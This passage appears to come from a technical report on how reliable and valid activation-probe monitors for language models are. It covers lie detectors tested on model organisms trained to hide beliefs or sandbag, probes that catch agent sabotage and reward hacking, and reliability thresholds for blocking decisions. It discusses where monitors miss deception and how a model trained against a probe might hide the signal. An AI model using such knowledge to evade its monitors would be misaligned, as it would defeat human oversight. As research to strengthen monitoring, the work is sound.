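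3. **Measure error rates at the old threshold.** Count false alarms on ordinary and borderline harmless cases separately, using the same alarm unit as in deployment, and count how many harmful cases the monitor catches. If the monitor reads the model's replies or actions, the new model has to generate them afresh, and someone has to check the labels. In a small test by Duan, probes that read replies lost 0.082 in AUROC after updates, compared with 0.030 for probes that read prompts.

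4. **Find the threshold that would restore the target false-positive rate, and measure detection there.** This separates a shift in scores from a loss of ranking. It is also worth counting how many cases flagged before the update are still flagged at the new threshold. Neither Duan nor Shire and Kim report this, and two monitors with the same error rates can still flag different people.

5. **Choose the repair from those results.** The developer should decide what counts as a meaningful change before seeing them.

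| False-positive rate at old threshold | Detection at restored false-positive rate | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| On target | About as before | Keep the monitor |
| Off target | About as before | Reset the threshold |
| On or off target | Clearly lower | Retrain, or realign if retraining is impossible, then set a new threshold |

A developer who still has the labelled training texts should usually retrain the monitor. Alpman and Altun recommend this because running those texts through the new model and fitting another linear probe takes little compute, though Duan recommends trying realignment first. Realignment is more useful when the original data are private or deleted, or when the developer needs a temporary fix. If the monitored behaviour has changed, the developer needs new labels whether they retrain or realign.

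A developer who retrains the probe should reuse the same training texts and seed to avoid unnecessary variation. They should then calibrate the new probe on one part of the stored harmless cases and check its false-positive rate on the rest.

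## When a consistent monitor detects the wrong thing

A monitor can give the same scores after every retraining and have the same error rates after every model update, yet respond to something other than the danger it is meant to detect.

### The limit that unreliability sets

Unreliability limits validity, as the first section noted. To derive the limit from the classical model, X = T + E, let Y be an outcome that the score should predict, such as an expert's rating of how suspicious each conversation is. The limit follows in four steps:

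1. Random error is unrelated to the outcome, so X and T have the same covariance with Y.
2. A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations. The correlation of X with Y is therefore the correlation of T with Y, multiplied by SD(T)/SD(X).
3. Reliability is var(T)/var(X), so SD(T)/SD(X) is its square root. This gives corr(X, Y) = corr(T, Y) × √reliability.
4. No correlation can exceed 1, so corr(X, Y) cannot exceed √reliability.

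A monitor with a reliability of 0.50 can correlate at most √0.50, or 0.71, with any other measure. This limit applies to the single illustrative probe, which has a Φ of 0.50, when the data combine scores from many retrained versions. Within one version, shifting every score equally doesn't change a correlation, so Eρ² applies and the limit is √0.57, or 0.75. Averaging five instruction pairs with two seeds raises the 0.71 limit to 0.92. These limits hold only for traffic like that in the G study, because reliability depends on the mix of traffic.

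The limit applies to versions drawn at random, so a particular version can exceed it. If an instruction pair happens to suit the danger being monitored, the part of its scores that the G study counts as error may be the useful part. This is one possible explanation for the success of Natarajan and colleagues' matched probes. The limit is loose when the outcome is a rare yes or no. Normally distributed scores can correlate at most 0.27 with a label that applies to 1% of cases, however reliable the scores are.

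High reliability doesn't guarantee that a monitor detects the danger, because the formula also contains corr(T, Y), the correlation between the universe scores and the expert's ratings, which a G study doesn't measure. Suppose this correlation is only 0.30. Raising Φ from 0.50 to 0.84 then increases the monitor's correlation with the ratings from 0.21 to 0.27, and a perfectly reliable monitor would reach 0.30. If the universe scores are unrelated to the danger, the monitor's correlation is zero at any reliability.

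### How standardizing can make a monitor worse

Standardizing a measurement, for instance by fixing the instruction pair, raises the reliability coefficient but can lower validity. Psychologists call this the reliability–validity paradox. Brennan explains it with Michael Kane's 1982 distinction between the narrow universe that a standardized test samples and the broad one that its users care about.

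For the illustrative monitor, the narrow universe contains all seeds but only one instruction pair, and the broad one contains all acceptable pairs. The interaction × pair component, 0.20, counts as real variance in the narrow universe and as error in the broad one. With the components for interactions (0.50), interaction × seed (0.03) and the residual (0.15), this gives three ratios:

- The narrow reliability is (0.50 + 0.20)/0.88 = 0.80. It describes how well one score reflects the average over seeds for that pair.
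- The link between the two universes is 0.50/0.70 = 0.71. It describes how well the average for one pair reflects the average over all pairs.
- The broad coefficient is 0.50/0.88 = 0.57, the product of the other two.

The table shows what happens if the interaction × pair component changes and the others stay the same.

| Interaction × pair | Narrow reliability | Link to broad universe | Broad coefficient |
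|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.46 |

The more the scores depend on wording, the more reliable the standardized monitor looks and the less its scores generalize to other wordings. Kane treats the broad coefficient as a squared validity coefficient. Brennan points out that it is also an ordinary generalizability coefficient (the Eρ² of 0.57 from earlier), so a developer should focus more on stating the intended inference than on what to call it.

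Even the broad universe may be too narrow, because instruction pairs, however varied, contain only lies that someone told the model to tell. A developer who wants to detect unprompted deception would need to include examples of it too, and few confirmed examples exist.

### Shortcuts that every version learns

As with the formatting cue in the first section, an error shared by every version becomes part of the universe score. Suppose every illustrative probe responds partly to signs of deception and partly to topic, because the deceptive training examples mention secrets and cover-ups more often. The universe-score variance of 0.50 might then consist of 0.10 from deception and 0.40 from topic. The G study would yield the same components and coefficients as before, but a single probe's scores would correlate with the deception part at only √(0.10/1.00), or 0.32. Averaging five pairs with two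 seeds would raise this to 0.41, and averaging infinitely many probes would raise it to 0.45.

In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues found a shortcut of this kind in detectors for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. The detectors caught 89% of cases when tested on a mix of text from several models, but 2% when the researchers controlled for which model had written the text. They had learned to recognize the models, and could tell one model's honest text from another's. These detectors worked on embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text, so they aren't activation monitors, but any trained classifier could make the same mistake.

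A deception probe could plausibly learn to detect the topic of deception instead of deceptive behaviour. *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes* introduced what researchers now call the Apollo probe, after the organisation that built it. The probe responded much more strongly to material related to deception than to ordinary chat, so its developers warned that it may partly detect the topic. If it does, a threshold set on ordinary chat would produce too many false alarms on honest conversations about fraud or espionage.

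A consistent monitor might also be detecting role-play. All of Natarajan and colleagues' general rewordings tell a model to be honest or dishonest, so a probe could learn to recognize a model acting out a dishonest part. Their main honest prompt also begins with "Pretend", so the probe can't tell honest from dishonest prompts by detecting pretense alone. But it could still respond to a villain's lines in a play, and testing ten paraphrases of the instruction wouldn't rule that out.

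### Testing lie detectors on models with known beliefs

To test whether a detector responds to lying, researchers need cases where they know what the model believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. By this definition, a model trained to say that the sky is green may not be lying, because it may have come to believe the statement or may produce it by reflex.

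This matters because researchers often test detectors on "model organisms", models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of these and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. The usual base model, Llama 3.3 70B, is also unreliable when asked about itself. According to a summary of the study, *Did you lie*, the ordinary version falsely claimed to have things like hidden goals on 17% to 27% of questions.

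The team therefore trained 13 new organisms from two versions of Qwen, a Chinese open model with 27 billion parameters. Four types had hidden habits, such as inventing citations on AI safety or promoting themselves over rival models. Two believed the user was male or female, and one deliberately did badly on maths questions in English. Each reasoned openly about its secret in its chain of thought, the text a model writes before answering, but denied it in the answer.

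A model could also learn to write such reasoning by reflex, so the researchers gave some organisms tasks that depended on the belief without mentioning it. In French, for example, "I was pleased" takes a different form when the speaker is a woman. The gender organisms acted on their belief in 60% of such cases with the older Qwen and 78% with the newer one. On 94% of new questions, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming.

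Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors:

- The Apollo probe averages its scores over the tokens of the model's reply.
- The Did-You-Lie probe, which is new, reads the activation where the model answers yes or no to the question of whether it lied.
- The unrelated-questions classifier uses the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 irrelevant yes/no questions.
- The chain-of-thought judge is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the reasoning and the reply.

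They first tried the four detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, using prompts that told or pressured the models to lie about trivia. All four did better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. But every detector that couldn't read the reasoning did much worse on the trained organisms. The table gives median results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so 0.50 is chance.

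| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained organisms | AUROC, prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The chain-of-thought judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms. This comparison favours the judge because the researchers had selected organisms that stated their beliefs in their reasoning.

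The team trained new detectors for every organism, so this isn't the problem of a frozen monitor on an updated model. Part of the problem is the thresholds, which Cooney and colleagues set on ordinary chat. The two probes have the same AUROC but quite different balanced accuracies. With normally distributed scores of equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. The Apollo probe therefore lost accuracy both because it ranked answers less well and because its threshold was in the wrong place. The team had already corrected an error in the original code for setting this probe's threshold, which reduced the share of deceptive replies it caught at a 1% false-positive rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

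A further experiment separates two causes of the poor ranking. The researchers gave the written instructions they had used to create the gender organisms to models that had not been fine-tuned. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still had a balanced accuracy close to chance, so they apparently don't detect this style of lying at all. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that the fine-tuning had weakened it.

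The study used organisms from only two closely related models. The team made them by training on transcripts of instructed behaviour, so lies that arise in ordinary training could be easier or harder to detect. The team also did not train the organisms to evade the detectors.

A lie detector also has no deception to detect in a model that sincerely endorses what it is doing. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) found that probes largely missed models that treated their harmful conduct as right.

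### Two more encouraging results

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Telling FIBS*. Their research group, FAR.AI, built a training set of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half the transcripts contain a falsehood, and in nearly all of those the text itself shows that the statement is false. About three-quarters of the transcripts are existing conversations with an added question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a true or false reply. These include all four combinations of honest and dishonest first and second answers, so a probe can't succeed by detecting only whether the first answer was a lie. The team also balanced the honest and dishonest transcripts by length and number of messages.

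When they use a probe, they usually append a question of this kind, score the transcript once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and take the difference. If the topic adds the same amount to both scores, that amount cancels out.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two collections of computer tasks in which researchers tell some agents to carry out a hidden side task as well as the user's request. The best AUROCs were 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language-model monitors that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The difference was larger at a strict threshold. With a 1% false-positive rate on the largest Qwen model, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage had begun than a monitor based on the open model Kimi K3. (They set the thresholds on the test steps themselves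 and counted false alarms per step, both of which flatter a monitor that would stop whole tasks.)

They also tested the probes on hidden beliefs, using seven of Cooney and colleagues' organisms and one of their own. Their own organism secretly steers business customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, but has no such goal with free users. It denies the goal to both groups, so the same denial is a lie to business customers and honest to free users. With business customers, the probe separated these lies from honest denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.997 and caught 94% of them at a 2% false-positive rate. With free users, it flagged only 2% of the Bird Labs denials, but the AUROC was still 0.75, compared with about 0.5 for a probe that doesn't respond to the topic. Either the topic affects the score or a trace of the belief remains.

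An agent hacks its reward when it gets a high score by cheating, for example by copying a known solution instead of solving the problem as instructed. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) tested three open models on three agent benchmarks and reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark. Goodfire averaged the activations for simple synthetic code examples with cheating and for examples without it, then used the difference between the averages as a direction to monitor. It says these probes catch cases that chain-of-thought monitors miss and generalize well beyond their training data.

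To check what the direction represents, Goodfire looked for internet texts that activate it strongly. One describes manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, and another describes a program that secretly stored information in images. These examples make it unlikely that the probe had only learned some quirk of the synthetic code. But the texts only discuss cheating, so they are equally consistent with a probe that detects the topic. Testing the probe on an agent that honestly reports a flaw in its own test would be a good way to distinguish detecting cheating from detecting discussion of it. Test sets also need plenty of honest attempts, because when 96% of attempts involve hacking, a monitor that flagged everything would be right 96% of the time.

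### Why the lie-detection results differ

The agents in SHADE-Arena and BashArena followed instructions to misbehave, and their actions were visible in the text. Cooney and colleagues' detectors also did well on prompted lies. The results conflict only on the shared organisms, where the FAR.AI team compared the probes directly. The table gives AUROCs, with a range for single-layer probes because their results vary by layer.

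| Organisms | Did-You-Lie probe | FAR.AI, single-layer linear probes | FAR.AI, multi-layer probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hidden habits | about 0.74 | 0.72–0.80 | 0.91 |
| Beliefs about gender | about 0.83 | 0.81–0.92 | 0.95 |
| Underperforming at maths | about 0.74 | 0.60–0.79 | 0.70 |
| Median | 0.75 | 0.74–0.86 | 0.94 |

The multi-layer probe is a small neural network that reads six layers and every token of the last exchange. This design accounts for 0.09 of the 0.19 gap in the medians if the comparison uses the best single layer, and for the whole gap if it uses the worst. In the first case, the rest comes from the training data, the questions, the choice of honest answers and other differences that Hollinsworth and colleagues haven't separated. A crossed study could separate them by training both kinds of probe on both datasets and scoring the same answers.

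The choice of measure makes the disagreement look larger than it is. Cooney and colleagues emphasize balanced accuracy at a strict threshold, and FAR.AI emphasizes AUROC. At a 2% false-positive rate, the multi-layer probe caught a median of 40% of the organisms' lies, ranging from 5% to 94%. That corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 0.69, not far above the 0.65 of the Did-You-Lie probe. (The thresholds came from different data, so this is only a rough comparison.)

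Some of the remaining errors may be errors in the labels. The multi-layer probe did worst on the maths organism, with an AUROC of 0.63 when the chain of thought was absent. This rose to 0.93 when the researchers put an example of the organism's poor maths earlier in the conversation. They suggest that the organism doesn't always believe it does maths poorly until something reminds it. But the example also puts evidence of the lie into the text, which makes the task more like the probe's training data and could itself explain the rise.

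The evidence supports using probes to catch visible sabotage, at least by agents that act on instructions, but it doesn't justify concluding from a low probe score that a model has no hidden goal.

### Checks to run beside a G study

The test set should include harmless conversations that share the topic, format and tone of the dangerous ones. For a deception monitor, these could be honest answers about fraud, actors' lines and truthful denials. The developer can score them with all the probes from the G study and compare group averages, which are good estimates of the universe scores. Suppose honest conversations about deception average 1.0 higher than ordinary chat, and deceptive conversations average only 0.2 higher than the honest ones. Then most of the signal the probes share is a response to topic. If possible, the harmful and harmless cases should come from the same model, as Lin and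 colleagues' results show.

Testing a monitor on new examples of a familiar kind of danger can't show whether it would detect other kinds. In a study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers elicited lies from open models in 12 settings and fine-tuned the same models to say whether they had lied. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie. When the researchers trained on half the kinds and tested on the other half, the AUROC was about 0.70 to 0.75. These detectors were whole models rather than probes, but the same test design works for both. A developer should leave each kind of danger out of training in turn and report every result, because an average can hide a kind that the monitor misses entirely.

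FAR.AI has since published *SynthDeception* (2026), a synthetic collection of agent scenarios from several domains, and used it to test the earlier probes. A separately built dataset is a useful test because it is less likely to repeat the accidental cues of the original.

If a text-only baseline (a language model that reads only the transcript) does as well as the probe, the result is no evidence that the probe detects anything hidden. The probe may still be worth having because it takes little compute. The baseline needs the same information as the probe, except for the activations. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* describes a lie-detection contest set up this way. Entrants in one track could read the conversation and question the model, and those in the other could also read its activations.

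Asking the monitored model directly is another baseline, and it is surprisingly strong. Across the eight organisms in the FAR.AI study, the multi-layer probe had a median AUROC of 0.908, while comparing how likely the model was to answer yes or no to "Did you respond truthfully?" gave 0.913. On the agent tasks, the best probes beat this baseline at a 1% false-positive rate, so the value of reading activations depends on which danger is being monitored. The strongest test uses pairs like the Bird Labs denials, where the reply is the same but only one version is a lie, because a monitor that reads only the reply can do no better than chance.

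A developer should run these checks before adding more probes to an average. If the probes rely on the same shortcut, averaging them will make the false alarms from that shortcut more repeatable.

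## How much reliability to require for each kind of decision

A monitor can detect the right thing and still be too inconsistent for its job. How consistent it has to be depends on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm only adds a line to a log, it matters little that retraining the monitor would change which conversations it flags. But if an alarm ends the conversation, an arbitrary choice in training partly decides which users get blocked.

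### What alarms do in real systems

Google DeepMind's Gemini probes score the user's prompt. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system can run a misuse mitigation instead of continuing the reply. Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade in which the probe passes uncertain prompts to a language model. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, Google DeepMind and Anthropic now both deploy cascades that start with a probe.

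For each probe design, Kramár and colleagues trained probes with 100 seeds and kept the one that did best on validation data. Choosing the best seed instead of a middling one cut the weighted test error by a median of only 0.003, while the best design's error was 0.039 lower than the plain linear probe's. To compare designs, they resampled the seeds, which accounts for variation from the seed but not from the training data or the model's checkpoint. Their results can't show whether two seeds with similar error rates would flag the same prompts.

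In Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, an alarm from the probe sends the exchange to a larger classifier, and the system then decides from a weighted average of the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it act. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. In separate testing, testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand, compared with 0.019 for the oldest system. The paper gives no confidence intervals for its comparison with earlier systems. If discoveries are independent, finding one is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, so chance could explain the difference.

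OpenAI uses probes to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) puts activation probes at "Layer 0", followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response. A probe alarm therefore presumably leads to further review rather than an immediate block.

Reflection AI built its Iris Cyber Probe to steer the model towards a safe reply as soon as a harmful request appears. If the model then refuses, the probe's score should drop and the reply can continue. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) divides agent sessions into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. With a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless validation sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test data and flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions.

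| Monitor | What follows an alarm | Some published rates | Facets missing from the published uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini research probe | A mitigation, or a check by a language model | Flags 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of harmless security prompts; misses 8.6% of short attacks | Training data, checkpoint |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | A larger classifier, then possibly a refusal | Escalates 5.5% of traffic; refuses 0.05% | All of them |
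| Iris Cyber Probe | The system steers the reply | Flags 5.44% of harmless test sessions; catches 93.1% of harmful chunks | Seed, training data, calibration, checkpoint |

The Gemini figures are for the probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for further experiments. The production probes drew on their work but may have different error rates.

Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that their standard errors come from resampling test conversations with the probe, threshold and labels held fixed. The false-positive rate varied widely with the source of the test data. It was 0.56% on 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, 2.5% on synthetic sessions, 6.9% on deployment data and 19.3% on sessions from the testing company Gray Swan, though the last figure has a standard error of 8.6 points. A developer who assumes the probe has a fixed false-positive rate of 5% could be wrong by a factor of four or more in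 either direction.

Some deployed monitors don't read activations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which Claude assesses its own conversations and gives each a priority score for human review. At a 1% false-positive rate, it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags. The 78% measures agreement with another monitor, so it isn't directly comparable with a detection rate on known attacks.

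None of these publications appears to report a reliability coefficient for individual scores, or how many flags would repeat after retraining.

### Conventional cutoffs

In the 1978 edition of *Psychometric Theory*, Jum Nunnally recommended a reliability of 0.70 only for the early stages of research, though many researchers cite the book for 0.70 as a general minimum. He considered 0.80 adequate for basic research, where small errors average out over many people. For important decisions about individuals, he called 0.90 the minimum and 0.95 the desirable standard. Blocking a user is a decision about an individual, so by his standard a monitor that blocks users needs a reliability of at least 0.90.

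In 2016, Terry Koo and Mae Li proposed rating intraclass correlations below 0.50 as poor, 0.50 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.75 to 0.90 as good and above 0.90 as excellent. They apply these ratings to the 95% confidence interval rather than the estimate, so a value of 0.92 with an interval from 0.70 to 0.97 is "moderate to excellent". They also advise using at least 30 varied cases. This advice needs care when testing a monitor, because an unusually varied test set inflates the coefficient.

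Manufacturers use stricter rules for gauges, the tools that measure parts. The US car industry's manual on measurement systems treats a gauge as generally acceptable if its error is under 10% of the total variation and unacceptable if it is over 30%. These percentages are ratios of standard deviations, so the developer has to square them to compare them with a reliability:

- 10% error: reliability = 1 − 0.10² = 0.99
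- 30% error: reliability = 1 − 0.30² = 0.91

Someone who mistook the 30% for a share of variance would think that a reliability of 0.70 was enough. The manual warns against accepting or rejecting a gauge on these limits alone. It also allows engineers to divide the error by the part's tolerance (the range of sizes that will still fit), which ties the requirement to the decision.

In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) proposes reliability cutoffs for evaluations of AI agents. For Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters, Caban asks for 0.67 in exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety, bias and risk, and 0.80 when a score decides whether a system may be deployed. For continuous scores, Caban asks for an intraclass correlation of 0.70. The 0.67 comes from Krippendorff's own guidance, and Caban labels the 0.70 and 0.80 for alpha as proposals.

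These conventions contradict one another. A reliability of 0.80 would satisfy Caban's strictest requirement and count as good for Koo and Li, but it would fail both the gauge rule and Nunnally's test for individual decisions. Caban also writes that the popular bands for kappa that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977 have "no special authority in AI evaluation". Landis and Koch called their own divisions arbitrary.

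Caban's own survey shows that a fixed cutoff can be awkward to apply. Four raters (Caban and three language models) coded 55 papers on agent evaluation. They agreed well on which statistic each paper reported (alpha = 0.834), but less on whether the paper used it correctly (alpha = 0.549, below Caban's minimum even for exploratory work). Caban still reports that about 80% of the papers had a problem, but also gives the range of the four raters' figures, 61% to 84%. Stating the range is more informative than discarding the result or calling it reliable.

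### What false alarms cost when the danger is rare

The developer can instead work out the required reliability from the decision. To do this, they need to estimate how common the danger is and judge how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and a monitor catches 90% of these while flagging 1% of the rest. Out of a million conversations:

1. 100 are harmful, and the monitor catches 90 of them.
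2. 999,900 are harmless, and the monitor flags 9,999 of them.
3. The share of alarms that are correct is 90/(90 + 9,999), or 0.9%.

The next table shows the results if the developer can lower the false-positive rate and keep detection at 90%. This is optimistic, because raising the threshold to reduce false positives usually reduces detection too.

| False-positive rate | False alarms per million | Correct alarms | False alarms per harmful case caught | Harmless cases needed to certify the rate |
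|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% | 111 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.3% | 11 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% | 1.1 | 29,956 |

Blocking at the 1% rate would stop 111 innocent conversations for every harmful one. This would do more good than harm only if letting a harmful conversation through were more than 111 times as bad as blocking an innocent one. It plausibly is when the conversation gives help with a biological weapon, but it isn't when the conversation produces spam.

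Breaking even is a low bar, because a different threshold might do much better. If a missed harmful case costs m, a false alarm costs c and a share π of traffic is harmful, the average cost per conversation is

π × m × (miss rate) + (1 − π) × c × (false-positive rate)

The best threshold minimizes this sum. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds in a similar way. On their validation data, they gave one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts as much weight as ten percentage points of missed attacks. Because harmless prompts far outnumber attacks, this weighting can still treat one missed attack as much worse than one false alarm. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, then (1 − π) × c = 10 × π × m, so m/c = 9,999/10, and a missed attack is treated as about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If attacks were ten times as common, the same weights would give a ratio of only about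 100. A developer should therefore state the assumed base rate along with the weights.

People cannot review this many alarms unaided. At the 1% rate, a service with a million conversations a day would need about 50 reviewers if each can check 200 conversations a day, and they would find 90 harmful conversations. Long agent sessions take much more work to review. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation by the evaluation group METR that used about $400,000 of computing credits to analyse about 1,300 agent transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments.

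Language models do the reviewing faster but raise false alarms of their own. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports on a study in which language models caught about 98% of reward hacking, but only 40% of their alarms were correct. That share would be lower if reward hacking were rarer.

### From a tolerated error to a value of Φ

The base rate and the costs determine the threshold and the error rates. They do not determine how consistent individual decisions must be, because two monitors with the same error rates can flag different people. For that, the developer has to decide how much error to tolerate near the threshold. The dependability coefficient Φ, which counts shifts in every score as error, follows in four steps:

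1. Choose a margin, d. A conversation whose universe score is at least d from the threshold should get a dependable decision.
2. Choose the share of equally good monitors that may still decide such a conversation wrongly, for instance 5%.
3. If errors are normally distributed, the margin must be at least 1.645 standard errors for a 5% share. The standard error can therefore be at most d/1.645.
4. Write d as a multiple, k, of the standard deviation of universe scores. Since Φ is the universe-score variance divided by itself plus the squared standard error, it must be at least 1/(1 + (k/1.645)²).

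With a margin of one standard deviation, Φ must be at least 0.73. With half a standard deviation, it must be at least 0.92.

The formula also works in reverse and gives the conventional cutoffs a concrete meaning:

| Φ | Distance from the threshold at which 5% of monitors still decide wrongly, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.08 |
| 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 0.95 | 0.38 |
| 0.99 | 0.17 |

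At a Φ of 0.70, retraining could easily reverse the decision on any conversation within about one standard deviation of the threshold. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many conversations fall in that range and how the decision affects them.

This derivation places its requirement on the standard error, and Φ restates that requirement relative to the spread of traffic. The developer must therefore estimate Φ on harmless conversations that resemble real traffic.

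### A graded proposal

The requirements below are a proposal, and nobody has tested them on a deployed monitor. They get stricter as the consequences of an alarm get more serious. The lower end of the 95% interval for Φ must meet the required value, as in Koo and Li's bands, because a G study with few instruction pairs or datasets can easily overestimate Φ. "Repeat" means that a second monitor, built to the same specification, flags the same case.

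| Use of the alarm | Facets the study must cover | Φ, lower end | Agreement on flagged cases | Certified false-positive rate | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Seed | Report it | Report it | None; report the measured rate | After each model update; mark the date in the log |
| Escalation to a second check | Seed, plus training dataset or instruction pair | 0.73 | 90% of harmful flags repeat | What the second check can handle, such as 5% | Before each update goes live |
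| Automatic blocking | The same, plus wording of the user's message | 0.92 | 90% of harmful flags and 50% of harmless flags repeat | 0.1%, or lower if costs require it | Before each update goes live; no blocking until it passes |
| Evidence for release | The same, on the model awaiting release, plus unfamiliar kinds of danger | 0.92 | Ten versions support the same conclusion | What investigators can handle | A new study for every model |

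**Logging.** A wrong log entry does almost no harm, and requiring a minimum Φ might discourage developers from keeping logs at all. But developers need to know how noisy the scores are before comparing them across users or months. The date of each update also matters, because a jump in alarms on that day probably comes from the monitor rather than the users.

**Escalation.** Failing to escalate a harmful conversation is worse than escalating a harmless one, because the second check can only correct mistakes in conversations it receives. A reliability of 0.73 means that at least 95% of equally good monitors would escalate a harmful conversation one standard deviation above the threshold. That margin is wide, but the developer can accept it because lowering the threshold only creates more work for the second check.

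A 90% repeat rate means that a retrained monitor must still catch at least 90% of the harmful cases the previous version caught, which protects against missing known attacks. A developer who already accepts missing one attack in ten has little reason to accept a larger loss from retraining alone. The rule mostly matters for monitors with detection rates below 90%. If both versions catch 90 of the same 100 harmful cases, they must have at least 80 in common, so the repeat rate is already at least 89%. With 200 labelled harmful cases, a repeat rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

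The acceptable false-positive rate depends on how much flagged traffic the next stage of review can handle. Anthropic's larger classifier can handle 5.5% of traffic, while human reviewers could handle far less. At the retest, the developer can apply Shire and Kim's warning range and reset the monitor's threshold if the false-positive rate has at least doubled or halved.

**Blocking.** The threshold has to stay high to protect harmless users, so the developer cannot make up for noisy scores by moving it. The margin is therefore only half a standard deviation. Another argument gives about the same value. A blocked user should be more likely than not to be blocked by a retrained monitor too, since otherwise the block depends mostly on which version the company happened to deploy. With normally distributed scores and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, half of the flags repeat when two monitors correlate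 at about 0.92. (Both arguments rest on a choice of "half" that a developer could reasonably change.)

A developer can find and correct the cause of a repeatable false alarm, but nobody can explain or appeal a block that depended on a random seed. Repeatable false alarms may still seem worse because they harm the same people each time. That harm is real, especially if those people are mostly security researchers or nurses, so the developer should report false-positive rates for such groups separately.

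In the example above, the 0.1% rate allows about 11 wrongful blocks per attack stopped. A developer who considers that too many needs a lower rate. The 0.1% requirement is demanding but realistic, since Anthropic's system refuses 0.05% of traffic in total. Certifying that a monitor meets it takes a lot of data. At a stricter threshold, Reflection AI's probe flagged three of the 3,217 harmless coding sessions, or 0.09%, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.24%. With that many sessions, only zero flags would have certified 0.1%. Steering should meet the same requirements as blocking because it changes what the user receives without a further check.

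When a monitor is used to block requests, its reliability across different wordings matters because users rephrase. If a trivial rewording lifts the block, the monitor mainly stops people who don't try again.

**Release.** A developer who uses a monitor's results to argue that a model is safe to release is making a claim about the whole model. Averaging over thousands of tasks removes most of the noise in individual scores, but not a shift that affects them all. In the illustrative monitor, a single probe's average score varies with the choice of instruction pair and seed, with a standard deviation of 0.35, however many tasks it scores. A high Φ for individual tasks is therefore not enough. The conclusion should also hold for at least ten separately built versions of the monitor, each of which can be a single probe, because the aim is to see whether the conclusion depends on the instruction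 pair and seed. Even if all ten agree, up to 26% of possible versions might disagree, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 versions that all agree.

The detection rate matters even more. Suppose the model completes 30,000 independent tasks and investigators confirm no misconduct among those that the monitor flags. With perfect detection, the rate of misconduct would be below about 3/30,000 at 95% confidence. With imperfect detection, the limit rises:

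| Share of misconduct the monitor detects | Misconduct could still occur in |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 task in 9,000 |
| 40% | 1 task in 4,000 |
| 5% | 1 task in 500 |

The lower two figures are realistic for hidden goals, since they are the median and worst rates at which Hollinsworth and colleagues' multi-layer probe detected trained models' lies. A developer who doesn't know which row applies learns little from the absence of alarms. The release grade therefore requires tests on kinds of danger left out of the monitor's training data.

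The monitor is also much weaker evidence if the developer has trained the model to score low on it, because the model might have learned to hide the signal. Alfano and colleagues list this as an open question for their probe. Either way, a monitor can be only part of the argument. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed evaluations and adversarial audits.

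### What it would take to meet the requirements

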